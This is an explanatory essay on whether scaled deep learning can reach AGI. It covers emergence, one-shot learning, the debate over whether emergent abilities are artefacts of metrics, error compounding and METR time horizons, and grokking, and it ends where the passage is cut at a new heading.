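# Emergence at Scale and Single-Shot Learning as Arguments That Scaled Deep Learning Can Reach AGI

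## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can learn and do nearly all the cognitive work people can. Researchers disagree about what it would take to build one. Some think it requires no new theory of intelligence, because deep neural networks trained on large amounts of data are already roughly the right kind of system and mostly need to be made bigger. They cite two observations. The first is that larger networks can do things that smaller networks of the same design cannot, which people often summarize as "more is different". The second is that a large trained network can learn a new task from one or a few examples, which humans do easily and earlier AI systems did badly.

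The definition of AGI includes learning tasks as well as doing them. "General" means broad, not unlimited. A person who doesn't know surgery or Hungarian still counts as generally intelligent because she could learn either. A machine with an enormous but fixed set of skills would be very useful, but it would not be AGI in this sense because it couldn't learn to do a job that required other skills. This is why it matters how quickly these systems learn and how little data they need.

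### Training and prompting a language model

Most of the evidence comes from large language models, which are neural networks that read and write text. A neural network consists of successive layers of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters.

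The model handles text in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, it receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then checks which token did come next and scores the prediction. That score is the loss. For a single token,

loss = −ln *p*

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right token, and the loss on a whole body of text is the average over its tokens. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on it; one that gave it a probability of one in a hundred has a loss of 4.6; certainty would bring the loss to zero. After each batch of text, an algorithm called gradient descent works out which direction of change in each parameter would have lowered the loss, and shifts the parameter slightly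 that way. GPT-3 went through 300 billion tokens like this, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), which comes to something like 225 billion words.

A model learns some grammar, geography and arithmetic during training, without anyone programming them in, because they help it predict the next token. Some knowledge of chemistry, for example, makes the next word of a chemistry textbook easier to predict. The scale of a model means three quantities that usually grow together: the number of parameters, the amount of training data, and the computation used in training.

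Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights of a pretrained model. When Brown and colleagues wrote their paper, it typically required thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task. Developers also fine-tune with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the better ones. If a program can check the answers, as with many mathematics and coding problems, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

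Prompting does not change a model's weights. The user writes some text, and the model continues it. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting methods, includes a standard illustration with three lines: the instruction "Translate English to French", the worked example "sea otter => loutre de mer", and the unfinished line "cheese =>". A capable model continues with "fromage". A prompt is zero-shot if it has no worked examples, one-shot if it has one, and few-shot if it has several. Brown and colleagues used the term "in-context learning" for this adaptation to material in the prompt. They chose the term to stay neutral on whether the model learns the task from the prompt or recognizes one from its training.

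### Prosaic AI

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), named AGI built this way "prosaic" AGI. In 2016 he described it as a system that could replicate human behaviour even though nobody had found a qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* defines it more briefly as AI that looks like current systems. Christiano gave two main reasons for taking the possibility seriously. He knew of no convincing argument against it, and over thirty years, learning algorithms with a lot of data and computation had done surprisingly well against methods that required understanding how to think. He put the chance that people would build prosaic AGI above 10%, which was high enough for his purpose of persuading alignment researchers to start work on the case at once.

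Christiano was writing before GPT-3, and he expected reinforcement learning, not next-word prediction, to produce such a system. So "prosaic AI" covers AI built with known deep learning methods and ordinary improvements to them, not just ever-larger pretraining runs. Brown and colleagues thought that scaling up pure prediction would probably hit limits. They suggested learning objectives from humans, fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and adding images, all of which are prosaic. If pretraining alone failed, the wider claim could therefore still be true. But the claim would be impossible to refute if it counted every later improvement as prosaic, and the line between an ordinary improvement and a new idea is blurry.

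### More is different

The phrase comes from physics. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that ordinary matter, including living bodies, obeys a few fundamental laws that physicists know fairly well. But he rejected the inference that someone who knows those laws could reconstruct everything else from them. He argued that new properties appear at each level of complexity, and that understanding them takes research as fundamental as any other.

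His example starts with ammonia. The molecule is a pyramid with one nitrogen atom at the tip, slightly negative, and three hydrogen atoms at the base, slightly positive, so at any instant it has an electrical direction. But quantum mechanics lets the nitrogen slip through the triangle of hydrogens, which turns the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second, so over time the two directions cancel. Heavier molecules invert more slowly. Hydrogen phosphide, which has the same shape but twice the weight, inverts at a tenth of the rate. In phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, nobody observes inversion at a measurable rate, although theory implies that it must happen eventually. Sugar, with about 40 atoms, keeps whichever handedness it started with. Some crystals hold a permanent electrical direction, because reversing the whole crystal spontaneously would take longer than the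 age of the universe. The same laws apply to ammonia and to the crystal. They rule out a lasting electrical direction in ammonia and seem to rule it out in the crystal too, yet the crystal has one.

In this example the new property appears gradually. Anderson also discussed mathematically sharp transitions, but these are strictly sharp only in the limit of infinitely many particles. Everyday objects come close to that limit, but small systems do not. He also acknowledged that there might be no useful parallel between complexity in simple physics and chemistry and complexity in biology or culture.

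Scientists still disagree about what else "emergence" should imply. In a review spanning the sciences, McKenzie (2025) defines emergence by novelty, meaning that the whole has properties its parts lack. McKenzie holds that nobody has established whether features such as discontinuity or unpredictability are necessary or sufficient for emergence. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) uses a stricter definition from complexity science, which also requires that the new higher-level properties can be described more simply, with a few effective variables standing in for many interacting parts. A larger model that merely scores higher on a test might not meet that definition.

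A looser usage matters most for the argument about AGI. In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, Steinhardt (2022) applied Anderson's idea to machine learning and used "emergence" for any qualitative change that results from a quantitative increase in scale. He reserved "phase transition" for sharp changes. Uranium goes through a phase transition when it reaches critical mass, while the division of labour that develops as towns grow is emergent but gradual.

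Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, offered four cases from the history of his field:

- Learning from data became practical once storage was cheap. The idea of translating by statistics dates from 1949, but IBM published its first statistical translation model only in 1988. A gigabyte of storage cost more than $100,000 in 1981 and around $9,000 in 1990, in 2021 dollars.
- Deep neural networks lose to simpler algorithms when data and computation are scarce and pull far ahead when both are plentiful. In machine translation they made most of the earlier hand-engineering obsolete.
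- GPT-2 and GPT-3 could perform tasks from a prompt with few or no examples, although nobody had trained them specifically to do so.
- In "grokking", a small network that has already memorized its training problems starts, after much further training, to solve new ones.

The first two cases concern which method works best when hardware gets cheap, and the last concerns longer training of a single network. Only the GPT case is directly about networks gaining an ability by growing.

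Steinhardt conceded that four cases are few and that he might have cherry-picked them, so he also looked at how common emergence is in other fields. He found it in physics, economics, computer science and especially biology, which he considers the closest analogue because evolution and gradient descent both assemble simple, well-understood parts into wholes that are hard to understand. DNA has enough states to encode a genome, unlike small molecules. Haemoglobin carries oxygen efficiently because of a response curve that no small molecule could produce. A fruit fly's eye has 16,000 cells, which is near the minimum needed to make out objects. This survey changed his view about as much as the four cases combined, and he concluded that emergence should be the default expectation for machine learning. He argues from examples and does not count the things that grew without becoming qualitatively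 different. The argument also provides no way to predict which abilities will come next. The four claims in the summary of his series, *More Is Different for AI*, are mostly about how to forecast machine learning systems and how they might fail, and they do not include the claim that scale leads to AGI.

### Three things called single-shot learning

People use "single-shot" or "one-shot" learning to refer to at least three processes, and evidence about one of them tells us little about the others. Suppose someone invents a word and defines it once.

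When the *one example is in the prompt*, the model reads the definition of a new word and uses the word correctly for the rest of that text. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on this task. The weights do not change, so the definition does not carry over to a new conversation.

A developer can try to train a single example, such as a word's definition, into a model's weights by running gradient descent on it, perhaps repeatedly. If this works, the model knows the word in every later conversation, with no reminder in the prompt. The developer decides what to train on and when.

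Single-shot learning can mean that the system *retains what it learns from one experience in use*. For example, a user corrects the system's use of a word on Monday, and on Thursday, in a separate session, the system uses it correctly, although no developer has intervened and the user has not repeated the definition. The lasting change might be in the weights or in an external store such as a file of notes. This sense is the closest to how an employee learns in a new job. Continual learning is the wider ability to gain lasting skills and knowledge after deployment without losing existing ones. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists it as an open problem because a model normally stops learning for good once its developers deploy it.

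A related term, sample efficiency, refers to how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A system can be much more sample-efficient in one of these processes than in another. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* discusses a claim its author often encounters, that language models are sample-efficient when learning from examples in the prompt but not in training, and doubts the part about learning from the prompt.

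### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the case for scaling runs as follows:

1. Loss keeps falling as developers increase scale.
2. As loss falls, models gain abilities that smaller models lacked.
3. One of these abilities is learning new tasks quickly, from one or a few examples.
4. Quick learning supplies what training did not cover.
5. So scaled prosaic systems are a strong route to AGI.

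The first premise is about loss, which measures prediction, and the second is about what a model can do on a task someone cares about, so the argument needs a link between them. Brown and colleagues proposed one when they explained why they built GPT-3. They reasoned that because loss had fallen smoothly with scale, and in-context learning depends on absorbing many skills into the parameters, it was plausible that in-context learning would also improve strongly with scale. Premise 2 needs emergence only in Steinhardt's broad sense, so abilities that arrive gradually would support it as well as sudden ones, though sudden ones are harder to predict.

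Premise 3 draws some of its force from an older debate. Researchers had long treated learning from a few examples as a mark of human intelligence. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts that some took the poor performance of earlier machine learning systems as evidence that people learn by rapidly building models from prior knowledge, and not by pattern recognition alone. When networks trained only to predict text began to do well at few-shot tasks, supporters of scaling thought a standard objection had been answered.

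Premise 4 needs a broader sense of "learning" than the other premises do. No training set contains every task in the economy, so a system that can do nearly all cognitive work must learn some tasks as it works. An example in the prompt may be enough for a short, self-contained task, but a job that someone learns over months seems to require the third process, in which the system accumulates and retains experience.

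The word "strong" in the conclusion is also ambiguous. It can mean that developers who continue along this route will probably reach AGI, or that the route is more likely to succeed than the alternatives, even if its chances are poor. Christiano's "above 10%" is too low for the first meaning, and it would fit the second only if every alternative had a lower chance. Some people reject both claims. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, estimates that more than 95% of people in AI alignment, safety and governance treat language models as lying on a smooth path to superintelligence, a stricter target than AGI. He expects a different kind of system, which he calls "brain-like AGI", to get there. Gwern Branwen's "scaling hypothesis", by contrast, is a claim in the first sense. Evidence about scaled systems could in principle be enough to show that scaling will probably work,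 but showing that it is more likely to work than other routes also requires addressing Byrnes's alternative.

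## How steady gains in prediction become sudden gains on tasks

The loss of a language model falls smoothly as developers increase its scale. Researchers have traced this pattern over more than seven orders of magnitude, as Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. The curve is roughly a power law. In its simplest form,

loss = (*N*/*c*)⁻ᵃ

where *N* is the number of parameters, and *c* and *a* are positive constants that researchers fit to the data. (The Chinchilla equation, a fuller version, adds a term for the amount of data and a floor that loss cannot go below.) Every tenfold increase in *N* cuts the loss by the same percentage. If *a* were 0.1, for example, the cut would be 21% each time, so a loss of 3 would fall to 2.38, then 1.89, then 1.50. Nothing on such a curve marks the point at which a model learns to add.

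### Jumps on benchmarks

Wei and colleagues collected cases in which task scores did not follow this smooth pattern. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and inferred that nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models. They adapted the idea from Steinhardt, but his broad sense of "emergence" doesn't require unpredictability. Their graphs plot each model's test score against the computation used to train it, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). An emergent ability appears as a line that stays flat at the level of random guessing and then turns upwards.

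They showed eight such curves from five families of models. On a set of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of computation, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, or 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA needed about 10²³ FLOPs for a similar rise. For three-digit addition alone, *Large Language Models and Emergence* gives accuracies of 1% at six billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Brown and colleagues had already noted the jump between the last two sizes. The GPT-3 family has no model between them, so the graph can't show how steep the rise was.

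A second curve shows performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Models trained with about 10²² FLOPs or less did no better than guessing on average, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

The third case is Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model failed it when given one example, and Brown and colleagues suggested that the network's design or training objective might be to blame. But Google's PaLM kept the same general design and scored above chance after training with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, so greater scale overcame a failure that had seemed to be a reason to change the design.

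Factors other than scale also mattered. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion stayed near it. They suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons. Even the largest models did no better than chance on dozens of tasks. Wei and colleagues think models might learn some of these with further scaling but might never learn others.

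### How the choice of metric can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a right answer is *L* tokens long and the test gives credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and errors are independent of each other, then

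accuracy = *p*ᴸ

Raising *p* from 0.8 to 0.9 to 0.99 raises accuracy on a ten-token answer from about 11% to 35% to 90%. A model with *p* = 0.5 gets half the tokens right, but it would get all ten right only about once in a thousand attempts. It would most likely score zero on a test of 100 such problems, and a graph of test scores would then show no ability.

The loss on a token is −ln *p*, so the same accuracy can be written as *e* to the power of −*L* × loss. For GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition to rise from 8% to 80%, the loss per answer token must have fallen by a factor of about 11, whatever the length of the answer. The number of parameters rose by a factor of 13, which would normally reduce a language model's overall loss by much less. The metric therefore explains why a smooth improvement at addition looks sudden. But if the formula holds, GPT-3 also improved at addition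 much faster than at predicting text in general, which the overall scaling law does not predict.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having GPT-3 models of several sizes multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. They first rescored the same answers, replacing exact-match accuracy with token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the output. Under this score, performance improved smoothly with model size instead of jumping. They then went back to exact-match accuracy and generated many more test problems. On the larger test, every model scored above chance, including the small ones that had seemed unable to do the task. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

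For other models, Schaeffer and colleagues relied on published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. At most five of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence, and more than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had catalogued by hand appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives its highest probability to the right option and 0 otherwise. If the strongest wrong option has a probability of 0.26, raising the right option's probability from 0.24 to 0.28 changes the grade from 0 to 1. LaMDA's jumps disappeared when they rescored it on the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the truth.

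"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also shows that a change of metric can produce an apparent jump. As a simple network that compresses and reconstructs small photographs was enlarged, its average error fell smoothly. But when measured by how many images had an error below a chosen cutoff, the network seemed to gain the ability to reconstruct images suddenly. Chance may also account for some published jumps. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics and ten model families, which makes nearly 90,000 combinations where a jump could appear by chance.

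Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss on the right answers was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they considered the metric an incomplete explanation, partly because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be entirely correct. The multiple-choice argument addresses that objection, but it doesn't show that the metric explains every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports some jumps that remain under continuous metrics.

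Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim to have ruled out genuine emergence, and they lacked access to several of the models said to have emergent abilities, including PaLM and Chinchilla. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that bigger models perform better, but that there was no evidence that the whole was "greater than the sum of its parts".

### From ten tokens to long tasks

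The same arithmetic applies to a task with many steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and a single error ruins the task, a model has a 50% chance of completing a task of ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps.

| Chance of getting each token or step right | Accuracy on a ten-token answer | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 7 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 69 |
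| 0.999 | 99% | 693 |

Raising the success rate on a single step from 0.99 to 0.999 is a gain of less than one percentage point, but it lets a model complete tasks about ten times as long with the same overall chance of success. On a test of short questions, progress would seem to have nearly stopped.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this relation to argue that short tests understate the value of scaling. Roughly halving a model's error rate per step doubles the length of task it can complete, so task length can grow exponentially even as the gains per step shrink. They took their assumptions from Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, who had used the compounding of errors to argue that these models are doomed. The formula supports both arguments, because success shrinks exponentially with length at a fixed *p*, but length grows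 very fast as *p* approaches 1 at a fixed success rate.

Sinha and colleagues then tested how long models could keep carrying out a task. They wanted to measure execution alone, so they removed the need for planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. In the main experiment the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

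All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B (an open model with 32 billion parameters), fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, even though the task required no extra knowledge for the additional parameters to store. Sinha and colleagues did not try to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per model family.

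Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, possibly because the prompt was getting longer or because models were imitating their own mistakes. To separate these two effects, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of errors. When the record was entirely correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100, so length was no longer much of a problem for them. But they did worse the more errors the record contained, and increasing model size did not fix this. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from the same tendency that lets a model learn from examples, since in both cases the model continues the pattern in its prompt.

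Versions of Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Large models that answered directly could do no more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro could do 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Under the simple formula, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps.

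So the improvement came from both size and reasoning, and reasoning required a different kind of training and more computation when the model is used. This is good evidence for prosaic AI in the wide sense, but weaker evidence that larger pretraining runs would have been enough. Adding up numbers is also a very narrow task. Real work requires choosing between many possible actions, and Sinha and colleagues consider success on their test necessary but not sufficient for it.

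### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long people need to complete it. In the original version of its method, it timed people on about 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and had AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each agent, it fitted an S-shaped curve of the chance of success against the logarithm of human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the chance of success on that curve is 50%. In 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of the best agents had been doubling about every seven months.

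A simple explanation for these curves comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, measured in the time a human would take. The chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

success = 0.5^(*t*/*T*)

where *T* is the 50% horizon, which acts like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work therefore has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

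This model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes, which Ord considers within the margin of error. The model also predicts a 99% horizon of only 51 seconds, so an agent with a long 50% horizon can still have a very short one at the reliability many jobs require.

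The horizons have grown a lot since then. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) used more tasks and estimated horizons of 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the full series since 2019. In March 2026, METR's post *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* described a correction that lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with an estimated horizon of 16 hours or more.

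The qualification "or more" is important because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In June it described its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. According to METR's progress report for February 2026, most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, so few are long enough to show where the newest models start to fail. The tracker also omits some models and adds others long after their release. As Ord points out, the original tasks could be scored automatically, involved no other agents and had few limits on resources, which are easier conditions than those in most jobs.

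Under Ord's constant-failure model, the growth in time horizons means a large fall in the error rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical re-analysis of METR's data, cites a horizon of four minutes for GPT-4. That implies a 16% chance of failure per human-minute, compared with 0.07% or less for a horizon of 16 hours. But METR's trend is plotted against release dates, not scale. Over that period, developers made training runs bigger, but they also changed their training methods and the software around the models. The trend is therefore evidence about prosaic AI as a whole, and it doesn't show how much of the progress came from scale.

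### Where independence fails

All of these formulas assume that errors are independent, and real errors aren't. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this about their own model. If a model gets 90% of the tokens right in ten-token answers and its errors are independent, it will get 35% of the answers entirely right. But with the same error rate per token, that figure could be anywhere from zero, if every answer contains exactly one error, to 90%, if all the errors fall in the same tenth of the answers.

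On longer tasks, self-conditioning lowers success rates below what the formula predicts, because one error raises the chance of the next. Noticing and repairing mistakes raises them, because an error no longer ruins the task. People seem to benefit from such repairs. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. A constant failure rate would then predict about 0.4% success on 12-hour tasks, but their success rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed parts of a task, but also that the graph mixes people of different ability, which would have a similar effect.

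Tasks differ in difficulty too. Suppose half of the tasks in a suite are hard for an agent, with a half-life of ten minutes, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. The agent will succeed on 74% of ten-minute tasks. A single constant failure rate would predict 31% on forty-minute tasks, but the agent will succeed on 51%, because it fails nearly all the hard ones and passes nearly all the easy ones. The combined curve alone would make it look as if the agent became more reliable as it worked through a task.

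In 2026 Ord withdrew his hypothesis and concluded that failure rates probably decline over the course of a task. In the preprint *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) quotes his retraction and argues that METR's curves can't support the new conclusion either. Zhao proves that curves of the usual shape can arise even if failure rates stay constant or rise within each task, as long as tasks vary enough in difficulty.

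Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs on the same task, the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time. If the outcomes were independent, the figure would be about 60%. So an agent's failures depend to a considerable extent on the particular task rather than on chance. Zhao's estimates for five leading models in METR's older data suggest that the failure rate rises during a task, but they depend on assumptions that can't be verified from the data. In the newer data, whether the rate appears to rise depends on how METR obtained the human times.

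I think the compounding formula is still useful as a rough guide to why reliability matters so much. It is much less trustworthy for extrapolating from an agent's 50% horizon to its 99% horizon, or from short tasks to months of work. If a model fails because it lacks a skill that a task requires, reducing its random slips won't help with that task.

### Partial credit and finished work

A metric can create a jump, and probably did in many of the published cases. But all-or-nothing scoring often reflects what users need. A payment goes to the wrong account if one digit is wrong, and a program may not run because of a single character. Token edit distance can also understate serious errors, because it penalizes a mistake in the first digit of a sum no more than one in the last, though the first could put the total off by thousands.

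Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) goes further, arguing that the dispute depends on both a score's mathematical form and what the score means for mastering the task. Partial credit is the right measure for a rough translation, which is useful even with several mistakes. For work that nobody will check, a better measure is whether the system finishes the task correctly. On such work, a smooth improvement in the underlying probabilities can take a system from useless to useful over a fairly narrow range of scale.

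In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci ask whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail test but grows gradually on a finer one. The answer doesn't affect the second premise of the case for AGI, but it affects what one can infer from a jump. A jump that comes from the metric is no reason to think that anything new happened inside the network or that another jump is coming.

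### Why a jump in a score is not enough for emergence

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argue that a sudden change is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Emergence in their strict sense requires a simpler description of the system. In fluid dynamics, for example, an engineer can predict how water flows from its pressure and total mass without tracking any molecules. They also point out that a program may do nothing useful until someone adds its last loop and then work perfectly, but nobody would call that jump in performance emergence.

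They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold before anyone uses the word:

- adding components produces a new internal organisation that has a simpler description;
- the system undergoes a rapid change, such as a phase transition, that leads to a new organisation;
- the system forms compressed internal representations and uses them;
- it finds a small set of building blocks from which it can describe many cases;
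- it can use what it learned on one task to solve others.

Test scores alone can't establish the first four, because those are claims about what happens inside the network. Krakauer and colleagues think such claims are particularly hard to justify for language models. Molecules are simple and their collective behaviour comes from simple interactions, whereas a language model absorbs an enormous amount of structure from human text, and training adjusts each parameter individually. If training in effect programs a behaviour into the network, they see little reason to call it emergent.

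One candidate they discuss is OthelloGPT, a small network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, which seems to have formed an internal representation of the board. That representation would be the kind of compressed model they mean, but a later study described it as a large collection of separate rules of thumb. They also consider the evidence that the network relies on it weak, and the example involved no increase in scale.

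Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A calculator is very capable at arithmetic, but it can't adapt its methods to a new kind of problem. In their view, intelligence means solving many problems quickly with a few compact ideas that can be modified and reused, which they summarize as "less is more". They think language models show emergent capability at best.

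This is a good objection to applying the slogan "more is different" to benchmark graphs. It is a weaker objection to the claim that scaling produces useful abilities, because a system could do a job without a compact internal theory of it. Their account of intelligence is more directly relevant to AGI, because a model that learned each ability from a separate mass of training data could keep improving on every benchmark and still be poor at learning a new job.

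## Abilities that appear abruptly, and attempts to predict them

Some abrupt changes remain when researchers replace a pass-or-fail score with loss or the probability of the right answer, so the choice of metric can't explain them. Grokking, one of Steinhardt's four examples, is the best-understood case because the networks are small enough for researchers to analyze in detail.

### Grokking

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, to fill in tables of arithmetic. One table covered division modulo 97. In arithmetic modulo 97, numbers start again from 0 after 96, like the hours on a clock, so 95 + 4 makes 2. The network had about 400,000 parameters. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it could learn that 12 comes after 11 only from the equations. Power and colleagues trained it on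 half of the 9,312 possible problems and tested it on the rest.

The network answered almost every training problem correctly within 1,000 steps of gradient descent. On the other half of the table, which it had not trained on, its accuracy was still at chance and improved very little until about step 100,000. It then climbed, coming close to 100% only near step one million. Measuring loss instead of accuracy doesn't smooth this out, because loss on the unseen problems rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 and then fell.

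The delay was longest when the network had barely enough data to find the rule. On another table, which combines rearrangements of five objects, the network needed between 25 and 30% of the entries. In that range, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data, accuracy on seen and unseen problems rose roughly together.

### What happens during the plateau

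Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, examined the inner workings of a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it began to solve the others after roughly 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. They used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step unless learning from the data offsets the shrinkage.

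They found that the finished network does addition by rotation. It converts each number *a* into the angle 2π*ka*/113, where *k* is a whole number. Adding the angles for *a* and *b* gives the angle for *a* + *b*, and going past a full turn has the same effect as going past 113. For each possible answer *c*, the network then computes

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

which equals 1 if *c* is right. With a single value of *k*, some wrong answer would score 0.998, almost as much. But the near misses are different for each *k*. This network used five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added the five waves together, which left the right answer clearly on top. When Nanda and colleagues removed any of these waves from the output, loss rose significantly. When they removed everything else, it fell by 70%.

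Once they knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it existed earlier in training. One measure was the loss when they kept only the five waves. Another was the loss on the training problems when they took the five waves away, which shows how much the network still depends on memorized answers. Training split into three phases:

- *Memorization (epochs 0 to 1,400).* The network learned the training answers by heart and made no use of the five waves.
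- *Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400).* Training loss and test loss stayed flat. Meanwhile the network gradually built the rotation method and came to rely on it even for problems it had already memorized.
- *Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000).* Weight decay removed the memorized answers, and test loss suddenly dropped.

So most of the new method was in place before the test results changed. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures apply to small networks on one task, and that they have no general way to predict when the jump will come. They also needed the finished algorithm before they could track its formation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that researchers typically work this way, analysing the mechanism at the end of training and then going back to earlier checkpoints.

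The same review reports one successful prediction. Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one, in which weight decay favours whichever produces the right answers with smaller weights. They predicted that a network could also "ungrok", losing its ability to generalize, if it trained further on too little data, and their experiments confirmed it.

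Grokking depends heavily on the training set-up. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) controlled the size of the initial weights to induce grokking on images, language and molecules and to eliminate it on arithmetic. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression, a standard statistical method that uses no neural network. Each network also stays the same size while it groks. These experiments are good evidence that steady internal change can produce a sudden gain, but they provide little evidence about what happens when developers make a network larger.

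### A reported transition in a small language model

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) looked for a similar change in a model that writes text one character at a time. The model had 3.6 million parameters and was trained in five separate runs on about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare. Around epochs 230 to 250, it went from producing fragments to words such as "you", and the average length of its correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The ordinary loss curves showed nothing unusual.

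For their main evidence, Hong and Hong divided the output into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. Rare, independent events would give a ratio of 1. The ratio for correct words started near 1 and fell below it, while the ratio for incorrect words did the reverse. Hong and Hong interpret this as a reorganization of the model's language.

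A simpler explanation is that the model gradually learned to spell, which would produce both trends. If each word is independently correct with probability *p*, the ratio is 1 − *p*, so it falls from 0.9 when a tenth of the words are correct to 0.1 when nine tenths are. The ratio for incorrect words moves the opposite way. The rise in word length is better evidence of a fairly quick change, but it comes from one tiny body of text. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a better-supported transition in language models, the abrupt formation of induction heads, which are circuits that copy patterns from earlier in the prompt.

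### A threshold in loss

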